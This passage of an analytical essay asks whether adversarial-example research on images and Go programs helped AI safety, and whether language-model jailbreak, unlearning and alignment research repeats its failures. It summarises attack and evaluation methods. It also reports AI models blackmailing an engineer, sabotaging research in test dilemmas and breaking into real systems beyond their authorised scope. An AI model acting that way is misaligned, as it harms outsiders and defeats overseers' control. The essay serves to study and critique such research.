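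Defenders of the field can reply that its own members exposed these errors. They published the attacks, and the field rewarded them, as the 2018 best paper award shows. They also wrote guidelines and built a shared test. Every designer whose work Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 either released code or supplied it on request, so others could check the claims. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defense for image classifiers worked, which is faster than most research fields can settle a disputed claim.

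The shared test also makes shortcuts visible. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four parts. It discloses both choices and warns that its scores are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. Readers can correct for that, which was rarely possible when every group ran its own attack.

This reply is right about the best-known results, but it doesn't explain why the same errors returned. Most of the thirteen defenses from 2020 came out after Athalye and colleagues had described obfuscated gradients and how to detect them. Carlini and others published their long set of guidelines in 2019, and the Sabre paper appeared five years later. Sabre was the second such case in two years at the same conference. The first was AI-Guardian, which Carlini attacked in 2023 and found to be no more robust than an undefended model, according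 to his *List of Publications*.

The Sabre paper also shows that publishing an attack on one defense does not ensure that researchers will try it on similar ones. The paper compared Sabre with a similar defense, ME-Net, without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in 2020. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that they had known this, and said they had used ME-Net only as a benchmark and did not mean to suggest that it was secure. But they had not tried the attack on Sabre, which was an obvious test.

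Ignorance was therefore only part of the problem. In a 2020 post, Carlini blamed designers' weak incentive to break their own work and a shortage of reviewers who know how to judge these tests. He wrote that reviewers tended to reject a defense unless it claimed high accuracy against every kind of attacker, so a careful paper with a limited claim was less likely to be accepted than one with an implausible claim. After Sabre, he similarly complained that a near-perfect score is more tempting to accept than a small improvement.

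The later cases don't show how common the problem still is. Carlini wrote about Sabre and AI-Guardian because their results looked wrong, and nobody has repeated the 2018 exercise of testing every eligible paper at a recent conference. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that specialists who follow the leaderboard can now reliably tell which defenses work, but peer review has not reliably kept out defenses that fail basic checks.

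### AI agents as testers

If skilled testers are scarce, AI agents could do some of the testing. In an early trial, Carlini attacked AI-Guardian using only code that GPT-4 wrote from his instructions. GPT-4 sometimes turned an ambiguous instruction into working code faster than he could have, but he still had to decide what to try.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents could do the whole job. They searched almost all the papers posted to arXiv in ten years and found 211 distinct image defenses with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of the papers describing these defenses, mostly because the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Those 46 papers provided 51 working defenses. They also added 24 simplified versions of published defenses, taken from a self-study course, which let them compare messy research code with clean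 exercises.

To break a defense, an agent given its code and 1,000 images had to alter the images, within the usual limits, so that accuracy fell below half its normal level. Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four steps: run the model, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then try an iterated one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defenses, 11 of the 51, but fewer of the exercises.

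Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and carried out a successful one-step attack on 13. Some of the remaining failures came from obfuscated gradients, which the agent never correctly fixed. A tool with that weakness would report good results for the defenses that most need skeptical testing. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a once-standard programming library.

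Results improved within months. In the conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses. A group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The models of late 2026 can almost certainly do better.

*Claudini* (2026) reports a stronger result in a related area, attacks on language models. Claude agents designed white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, but Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known ideas to break thirteen defenses. In their 2020 paper, they insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which now looks too strong.

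Cheap agents that attack defenses would change the incentives more than another set of guidelines could. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defense, so a conference could run an agent on every submission, and reviewers wouldn't need to be experts to see a defense fail. Even if the agent didn't break a defense, the test would give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Designers could also revise a weak defense until the agent no longer broke it.

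## What the research was worth beyond its own benchmark

Even though so many defenses failed, research on small perturbations could still have been worth the effort if it had drawn people toward other safety problems, or if its methods and findings had proved useful outside the ℓp ball.

### Whether attention spread to other problems

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya tried to find out where safety research was happening. They used a map, built at CSET, that groups scientific papers into clusters by who cites whom. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people instead of giving it a fixed formula). A keyword search produced 42 candidates. After reading titles and sampling abstracts, they kept eight clusters, with 15,197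 papers in all.

One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, held 4,406 of these papers, or 29%. The largest interpretability cluster had 3,521. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of the adversarial cluster's papers relevant to safety, compared with 62% to 86% in the other seven clusters. Counting only the papers estimated to be relevant raises the adversarial share to about a third. Toner and Acharya suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the topic's "perceived prestige" may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

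A share can't test it. If $O$ is the number of papers on other safety problems, then

$$\text{displacement}=O_{\text{without adversarial examples}}-O_{\text{observed}}$$

The observed number of papers outside the adversarial cluster is 15,197 − 4,406 = 10,791. If everyone in the cluster would otherwise have written the same number of papers on interpretability or reward learning, there would have been 15,197 such papers, and the displacement is 4,406. If they would all have worked on faster image classifiers instead, the displacement is zero. It could be negative if some people came for the adversarial examples and later moved to another safety problem. The adversarial share is 29% in all three cases, so it doesn't measure displacement.

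The answer could plausibly be zero. The same map had about 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI. The eight safety clusters held less than 1% of that total, so a computer vision researcher in 2017 had plenty of other things to work on. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at CSET, also estimates that safety research, very broadly defined, grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Adversarial examples could therefore take up a large share of safety research without any other topic shrinking.

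The method probably inflated the share too. The keywords included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", because researchers across machine learning use that phrase. Clustering by citation also favors a topic whose papers nearly all cite the same two founding works. Research on reward learning is more scattered, and Toner and Acharya warn that some of it may have been placed in clusters about ordinary reinforcement learning. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, which sampled papers differently, ranked adversarial attacks only sixth of eight risk types.

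Two newer counts use language models to sort conference papers by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly examines how little safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but the data also break safety research down by topic.

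| Topic | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
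| Control | 9 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |

These figures don't show that adversarial robustness fell from 29% of safety research to 13% or 6%. Silva counts the robustness of ordinary image classifiers as reliability, not safety, and the LessWrong analysis also has a separate class for reliability, so most papers about ℓp balls on CIFAR-10 probably don't appear in the table.

The boundary between adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave) also seems to differ between the two counts, but together the two topics make up 25% of safety papers in both. Attacking and hardening models is therefore still a large part of safety research, though much of it now concerns language models.

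The counts differ most importantly for the displacement question in the early years. In the LessWrong analysis, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. Silva finds that interpretability and related work already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. But one count includes only 26 safety papers for that year and the other 34, so a few borderline classifications could reverse the ranking.

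The newer data are more informative about whether safety in general entered the mainstream. According to the LessWrong analysis, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety community, as advocates of mainstreaming had wanted.

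The timing makes it hard to credit adversarial examples for this growth, though. The share was only 1.5% in 2023, ten years after Szegedy and colleagues' discovery, and then nearly tripled in a year. The arrival of capable chatbots is a much more likely cause. The bottom rows of the table show that the growth was also uneven, partly because research on control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned) and on deception often appears outside conferences, in preprints and blog posts that neither count covers.

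### Where leading researchers went

Some of the best-known robustness researchers took on safety roles, a shift that counts of papers can miss. In 2023, Aleksander Mądry became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks from the company's models, but OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025 to continue his research on attacks. Zico Kolter, who like Mądry had received one of the 2021 safety grants, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He now leads its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say over releases of new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report.

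These careers show that AI companies valued people who had spent years looking for worst-case failures, but they are weak evidence that the research led anyone to worry about advanced AI. All three researchers are prominent, and AI companies were hiring prominent machine learning researchers of every kind in those years. To learn more, someone would have to track everyone who published on adversarial examples in, say, 2018 and compare them with people who worked on object detection at the time.

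A person's job title is also weak evidence of what they do in the role. According to the same report, as of September 2026 Kolter had made no public comment on the series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems.

### Whether robust models cope better with ordinary change

Most errors that image classifiers make in everyday use involve no attacker. They happen because, for example, the lighting is unusual or a chair is lying on its side. If adversarial training made a model rely on more sensible features of an image, it might also reduce these errors, which would make the research useful even if nobody ever carried out an ℓp attack.

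Taori, Dave and colleagues, including Carlini, tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, using images altered by computer with noise, blur or adversarial perturbations. Others used new, unaltered photographs. ImageNetV2, for example, came from repeating the procedure that had produced the original ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet showed household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places.

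Comparing raw scores would have been misleading, because a classifier that does better on the original test set usually does better on new photographs too. The team therefore fitted a trend across ordinary models and measured how far each model was above it:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new photographs that the trend predicts from a model's original accuracy. The team called $\rho$ effective robustness. Suppose ordinary models with 75% accuracy on the original images typically get 63% on the new ones. A specially trained model with the same two scores has an effective robustness of zero, however well it withstands noise.

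Most techniques proposed for making models robust, including adversarial training, gave little or no effective robustness on the new photographs. Doing well on synthetic changes did not predict doing well on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap.

The next year, OpenAI's CLIP model strengthened the case that training data could improve robustness to natural shifts. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, without adversarial training, and it closed up to 75% of the gap in accuracy between the original ImageNet test and tests with natural shifts. But an attacker could fool CLIP without writing any code. In one demonstration, it classified an apple as an iPod because the apple had a handwritten label reading "iPod". A model can therefore have either kind of robustness without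 the other.

Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably carry over to another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2019 result by Tramèr and a colleague, who found trade-offs between resisting attacks under different ℓp norms, and between resisting ℓp attacks and spatial ones such as rotation.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) does offer some evidence of wider value. It found that adversarially trained classifiers were often better starting points than ordinary ones for training on a new task, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This is a real benefit, but it is a gain in average accuracy after more training, not the reliability in unfamiliar conditions that a safety researcher would hope for.

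### What perturbations revealed about networks

The research was more useful as a source of understanding. The most striking experiment is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), a group at MIT that included Mądry. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a new class at random and perturbed the image slightly until a classifier predicted that class. They then relabeled the image with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "truck". To a person, the labels in the resulting dataset look almost random.

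The team trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

Because the team picked classes at random, one image in ten got its true class back by chance, which could have helped the new network. A harsher version of the test ruled this out by shifting every image to the next class in a fixed order, so that all cats became "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of these images would do worse than guessing, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

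The network can only have learned the correct classes from the perturbations. The faint pattern that turns a cat into "deer" for one network therefore contains information that helps to recognize real deer, though people don't see it. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features. Networks use them because ordinary training rewards using anything that improves accuracy.

This explains why an image built to fool one network often fools another, which had puzzled Szegedy and colleagues. If both networks have learned the same non-robust features, both will respond to the same change. The finding also matters for alignment because it shows that a model can pass every ordinary test while relying on something different from what its developers intended. For example, high accuracy on images of deer is not good evidence that the model recognizes deer the way people do.

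The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* claims too much. In a published response, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful. So some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, while others are plain errors.

More recent work connects these findings to interpretability, now the largest safety topic in both conference counts. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, the crowding of concepts inside a network. Superposition is also one of the main obstacles to interpreting a network, because it tangles several concepts together. In small test networks, Gorton and Lewis found that reducing superposition made a network harder to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarial training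 also reduced superposition in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

If that holds for larger models, adversarial training could make networks easier to interpret. Some researchers already take the effect as given. The August 2026 entries in Waseda University's list include Adam Elimadi's paper *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* But there is little sign yet that anyone trains models adversarially in order to interpret them, and superposition is not the only cause of vulnerability.

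Some people who work on alignment have a much more negative view. They remember conference rooms full of posters about slightly different attacks and training methods for the epsilon ball, almost all presented as helping safety or alignment, and they think almost all of those claims were wrong. They are relying on memory rather than a count, but the results on natural photographs support them. The claim in 2018 that a better CIFAR-10 defense would make AI systems more reliable in general was testable, and it mostly failed. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments are a fair exception, though they were meant to explain adversarial examples, not to provide another defense.

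The critics also worry about using adversarial training for alignment, because it removes only the errors that an attack can find. If developers keep training until they can't find any more, the errors that remain are the ones they don't know how to find, and the model will look safer than it is. This is easy to believe, since past defenses passed their designers' own tests and still proved vulnerable.

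### Superhuman Go programs

Many safety researchers assumed that the problem would disappear as AI systems became more capable, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Image classifiers from 2014 were crude, so their mistakes were perhaps unsurprising. Researchers could test the assumption on programs that play the board game Go, which had been far better than any person for years.

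Go was also a hard test for the attackers. People who design Go programs expect opponents to look for weaknesses, so resisting such opponents is the main goal. The programs also use a neural network to search through many possible continuations before each move, which gives them a chance to reject a bad move before playing it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, probably the strongest Go program that anyone could download. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An amateur could beat their program, but it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then slowly surrounded. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the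 ring.

The same attack worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. More searching made the attack harder but did not stop it, even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. At about the same time, a separate group at DeepMind exploited its own copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program.

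The Go attacks are adversarial examples only in the broad sense. They don't fit the standard rules, since no ℓp ball limits the attacker and every move is legal. The general warning about worst cases carried over from the image research, but no CIFAR-10 score could have predicted how a Go program would handle rings of stones.

Adversarial training, the usual remedy, also carried over to Go, as did its weakness against new attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, training a new attacker against each defended program.

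| Defense | How it works | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated adversarial training | The team trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and started again | 81% |
| A different type of network | The team replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer | 78% |

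Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack well, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring. A person who had understood the first attack would probably have anticipated them. KataGo had learned to handle the examples it was shown without learning the general idea.

That failure matters for alignment because many alignment proposals rely on one model to train or check another. A system trained to get a high score from a helper model can exploit the helper's mistakes, as the cleaning robot could. The FAR AI essay rates this risk as high for methods that train a system against a learned reward, and as low to medium for methods that train it to imitate human examples, since imitation leaves it little to gain from exploiting such mistakes. FAR AI put the chance that somebody solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world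 at 20% and the chance that nobody ever does at 35%, and called both figures subjective.

The Go results are strong evidence that great skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but they leave open whether skill helps. The same essay notes that more capable image models are often somewhat harder to attack. It also points out that KataGo was already known to struggle with positions that require careful counting, so its flaw may come from a specific gap in its abilities that a more general system would not have. FAR AI's researchers contributed to both Go papers, but DeepMind's attack on AlphaZero was separate work. KataGo's attackers could practice for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, an advantage that real attackers often lack.

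## Whether language-model safety research is repeating the pattern

Alignment researchers often can't tell when a model has failed, whereas anyone can in image classification and Go. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that they risked repeating what had happened in his field, "but worse".

Carlini compared chatbots to image classifiers because both look fine on typical inputs and fail on the worst ones. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request will often answer it once somebody finds the right wording. But he thought the differences between the fields mostly made the alignment researchers' job harder. Image researchers had an exact goal and an automatic test, gradient descent, and their progress still stalled.

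The goal "never give instructions for building a bomb" is hard to test automatically. A test would need a function that equals 1 when an answer contains such instructions and 0 otherwise, and Carlini doesn't know how to write one. Even a perfect function would be little use to gradient descent, which needs a score that changes gradually as the attacker gets closer. Text is also harder to optimize than an image, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with a different one. Researchers get around these problems by optimizing a stand-in for the harmful answer. Carlini accepted that this sometimes works, but if an attack on the stand-in fails, some other wording might still succeed.

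He therefore expected that papers would claim robustness without defining it, and that nobody would be able to check the claims. He didn't think anyone knew how to test a language-model defense the way he could test an image defense.

The history of adversarial examples in images strongly supports Carlini's prediction about false claims, since they were common even where testing was easy. It is weaker evidence that language models will be harder to secure. Carlini said that text might be easier to defend than images. He also acknowledged that his field may have picked too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and control of every pixel.

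### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed the warning into a detailed argument. The paper first appeared online in 2025 and was published at ICML in 2026. Its other two authors are Carlini and Tramèr, so it is not an independent second opinion.

The paper checks six research areas for seven difficulties, such as having no clear definition of success or no way to reproduce results. Research on poisoned training data has all seven, while jailbreak research and unlearning research have six each. Research on detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data has the fewest, with three.

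Unlearning means making a trained model forget something, and it began with a precise definition. Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure, and $U$ a procedure that removes the example $x$ from the trained model. Unlearning succeeds if

$$U\big(A(D),\,x\big)\;\sim\;A\big(D\setminus\{x\}\big)$$

The right-hand side is a model trained without $x$, and ∼ means that the two models are indistinguishable, allowing for randomness in training. With a small classifier, a researcher can train the right-hand model and compare the two. Exact solutions exist, and the simplest is to retrain without $x$.

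Developers of language models instead want a model to forget a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or the content of the Harry Potter books. There is no obvious single training example $x$ to remove, because a model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia and reviews without being trained on the books. The developers also want the model to stay good at biology and virology, but nobody has defined exactly which knowledge in those fields is dangerous. Training a comparison model on data that excludes the subject is very expensive.

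The attacker is also stronger. In the work on images, an attacker could change only the input. Developers want unlearning to protect even models whose weights are public, and someone with the weights can change the model itself, for example by training it further. A model's failure to produce information is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed. Rando and colleagues cite several studies in which a model failed to produce information that its weights may still have contained. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini described related work by students he was advising, who showed that an attacker could still retrain models designed to resist harmful retraining. He said that many lessons from image defenses applied again, although the techniques were often very different.

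Jailbreak research has dropped the definition of an adversarial example and also the perturbation ball, which limits how far an attacker may change an input. Image researchers needed that limit to keep the right answer fixed, but a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. Jailbreak researchers therefore have no original prompt from which to measure a distance, and they almost always let the attacker write anything. Some limit still seems necessary, because a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has found no new weakness. The field has no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

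Researchers also have to decide which answers are harmful. Early studies searched the answers for set phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Rando and colleagues also warn about defenses that resemble the judge. Suppose 100 attacks produce 20 harmful answers and the judge detects 12 of them. A defense whose filter works like the judge blocks the same 12, so the measured success rate falls to zero even though eight harmful answers still get through.

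Someone without expertise can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work, so human judges aren't a simple solution. A defense must also leave the model useful, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Many companies update their models without announcing it, so an outside researcher may be unable to repeat last year's test.

According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas gradient descent had long outperformed people on images. This may soon be out of date, because Claude agents succeeded at designing such attacks in 2026. Their success doesn't show that agents outdo the best human attackers, but it makes Carlini's fear that testing would depend on "a bunch of humans trying their best" less likely to come true.

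Some language-model attacks also have an exact goal. In a prompt injection test, the attacker might try to make an AI agent send an unauthorized email, and a researcher can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that building a realistic setting for such tests is expensive and that the attacker still has a vast number of options. So the claim that language-model safety has neither a clear goal nor an automatic test fits jailbreaks and unlearning much better than prompt injection.

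### Whether better measurement would be enough

Schwinn and colleagues agree that language-model research is following the old pattern, but they put more of the blame on how researchers work. In their account, people studying image robustness pursued better benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous, standardized testing, which favored improvised defenses that only seemed to work. Schwinn had seen the same thing happening with language models early on. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily researchers could overestimate the robustness of a recently proposed defense.

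Schwinn also co-wrote *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which found problems at every stage of a typical safety test, from choosing the prompts to judging the answers. Small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable setups could make it impossible to compare two defenses fairly.

The effect of a small dataset is easy to calculate. Suppose a defense fails on 30 of 100 test prompts. The standard error of its failure rate is

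$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}}\approx 4.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

The true failure rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. A competing system that fails on 22 prompts looks clearly better on a leaderboard but may not be better.

In their 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues promised to publish a retrospective after a year or more. None seems to have appeared by December 2026, 22 months after they posted the paper, but related work has continued. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a shared toolbox for research on language-model robustness. A 2026 ICML paper led by Schwinn, which *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) cites, has the subtitle "LLM judges fail to reliably measure adversarial robustness", so at least one of the problems from 2025 seems to have persisted.

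Research on image classifiers also suggests that better measurement has limits, since AutoAttack made it easier to recognize good defenses but not to find them. Even with excellent tests, language-model researchers might likewise learn only that their problems are very hard, which would still be better than mistakenly believing they had solved them.

### Reasons to expect a better outcome

Rando and colleagues reply to several opposing views. One is that the problems they describe come from finally studying real threats. Researchers could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking that limits how many words the attacker may add, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can write whatever they like. Gilmer and colleagues had asked image researchers in 2018 to study similarly realistic attackers.

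This is a good answer to the complaint about imaginary attackers, but not to the one about weak testing. In October 2025, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr retested a dozen published language-model defenses and got past most of them.

Another view is that preventing jailbreaks is easier than classifying images. A classifier has to label every image correctly, so it must label guacamole as guacamole and never give that label to a cat. A chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, and it can refuse when in doubt. A developer who is willing to annoy some users can therefore make a chatbot safer by having it refuse more often.

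Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that are each harmless alone, so there is no single output to forbid. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behavior from patterns inside the model before it answers. Rando and colleagues compare this approach with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, and cite work that has already bypassed some of the new methods. The comparison is a fair warning, but the failure of one kind of detector doesn't prove that every later kind will fail.

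After Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave asked whether text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), each from a list of about 100,000. That gives

$$100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$$

possible prompts. An attacker who may change a million pixel values by up to 8 steps in either direction has 17 options for each value, or about $10^{1{,}230{,}000}$ possible images. By this count, text has far fewer degrees of freedom.

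But the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard they are to defend against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual limit on perturbations allows at most $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, versions of it. That is far fewer than the number of possible prompts, yet the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. Text's advantage also disappears when a chatbot accepts images as well. Carlini worried that text defenses might be easier to build but much harder to check.

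Companies also surround the model with filters and monitoring, much as Facebook does for spam. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems are somewhere in between, and a determined attacker looks for inputs that all the layers miss. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly helped protect users, but they object that such systems are too complex and secretive for outsiders to test rigorously. That is a reason to doubt a company's claims about its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail.

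The last counterargument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues say this may well be true on average but that worst-case security has barely improved. In the podcast interview, Carlini explained the difference with an image classifier that has 70% accuracy under attack, which he said means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works" to an attacker. Even if a newer chatbot cuts the success rate of each attempt from 30% to 3%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

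The reduction still helps if the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, but it helps much less when the attacker has a copy of the model and can practice in private. Whether newer models are safer therefore depends partly on who can get their weights.

### Narrow and broad gains in alignment training

Much of this dispute is about attackers, but alignment researchers can also focus too narrowly on a benchmark when no attacker is involved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Anthropic. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down, and some models blackmailed an engineer. Anthropic wanted to reduce this behavior in Claude without merely teaching it to pass the test.

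The team first tried the obvious approach, which was to generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior in them. They compared this with training on quite different examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The rates below are averages over three tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

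| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

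The last two methods did equally well on these tests. Anthropic also ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained to give advice did best on that audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment.

The same problem appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Such training closely resembles a defense against adversarial examples that blocks the standard attack but leaves the errors in place.

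The advice result is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the analogy, because training on one kind of material improved behavior in a very different situation. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped when combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training. More varied training environments helped too, much as more varied data had helped image classifiers with new photographs.

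Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that developers can influence how alignment training generalizes. They trained models first on documents about the values the models should have, then on examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This is encouraging for developers, but it also means that good examples don't determine which values a model will adopt, just as correct labels didn't determine which image features a classifier would use.

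Both projects come from Anthropic or its fellowship program. Their broader tests still measured average behavior, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and don't guarantee safety elsewhere. Neither team searched for the worst case as persistently as someone trying to break an image defense would. The results therefore show that alignment training can have broad benefits, but not that it makes a model robust.

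Outside reviewers have raised the same doubt about Anthropic's wider case for safety. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it would very likely have noticed any severe and pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

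This is the old problem of a test that doesn't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, Anthropic let outsiders read its safety case before any catastrophe had happened, and they publicly called the evidence inadequate. In image research, such criticism usually came after publication, from whoever chose to examine the work.

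### Misalignment without an attacker

The main weakness of the analogy is that a misaligned AI agent can do harm when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, whereas an image classifier rarely mistakes a pig for an airliner unless somebody has built the image to fool it. Jailbreak researchers study what a hostile user can get a model to do, while much of the worry about alignment is about what the model will do for an ordinary user or for its own developer.

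Recent incidents illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behavior when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

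The testers had asked for hacking and Anthropic had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so these weren't ordinary uses. But nobody was trying to trick the models into attacking outsiders.

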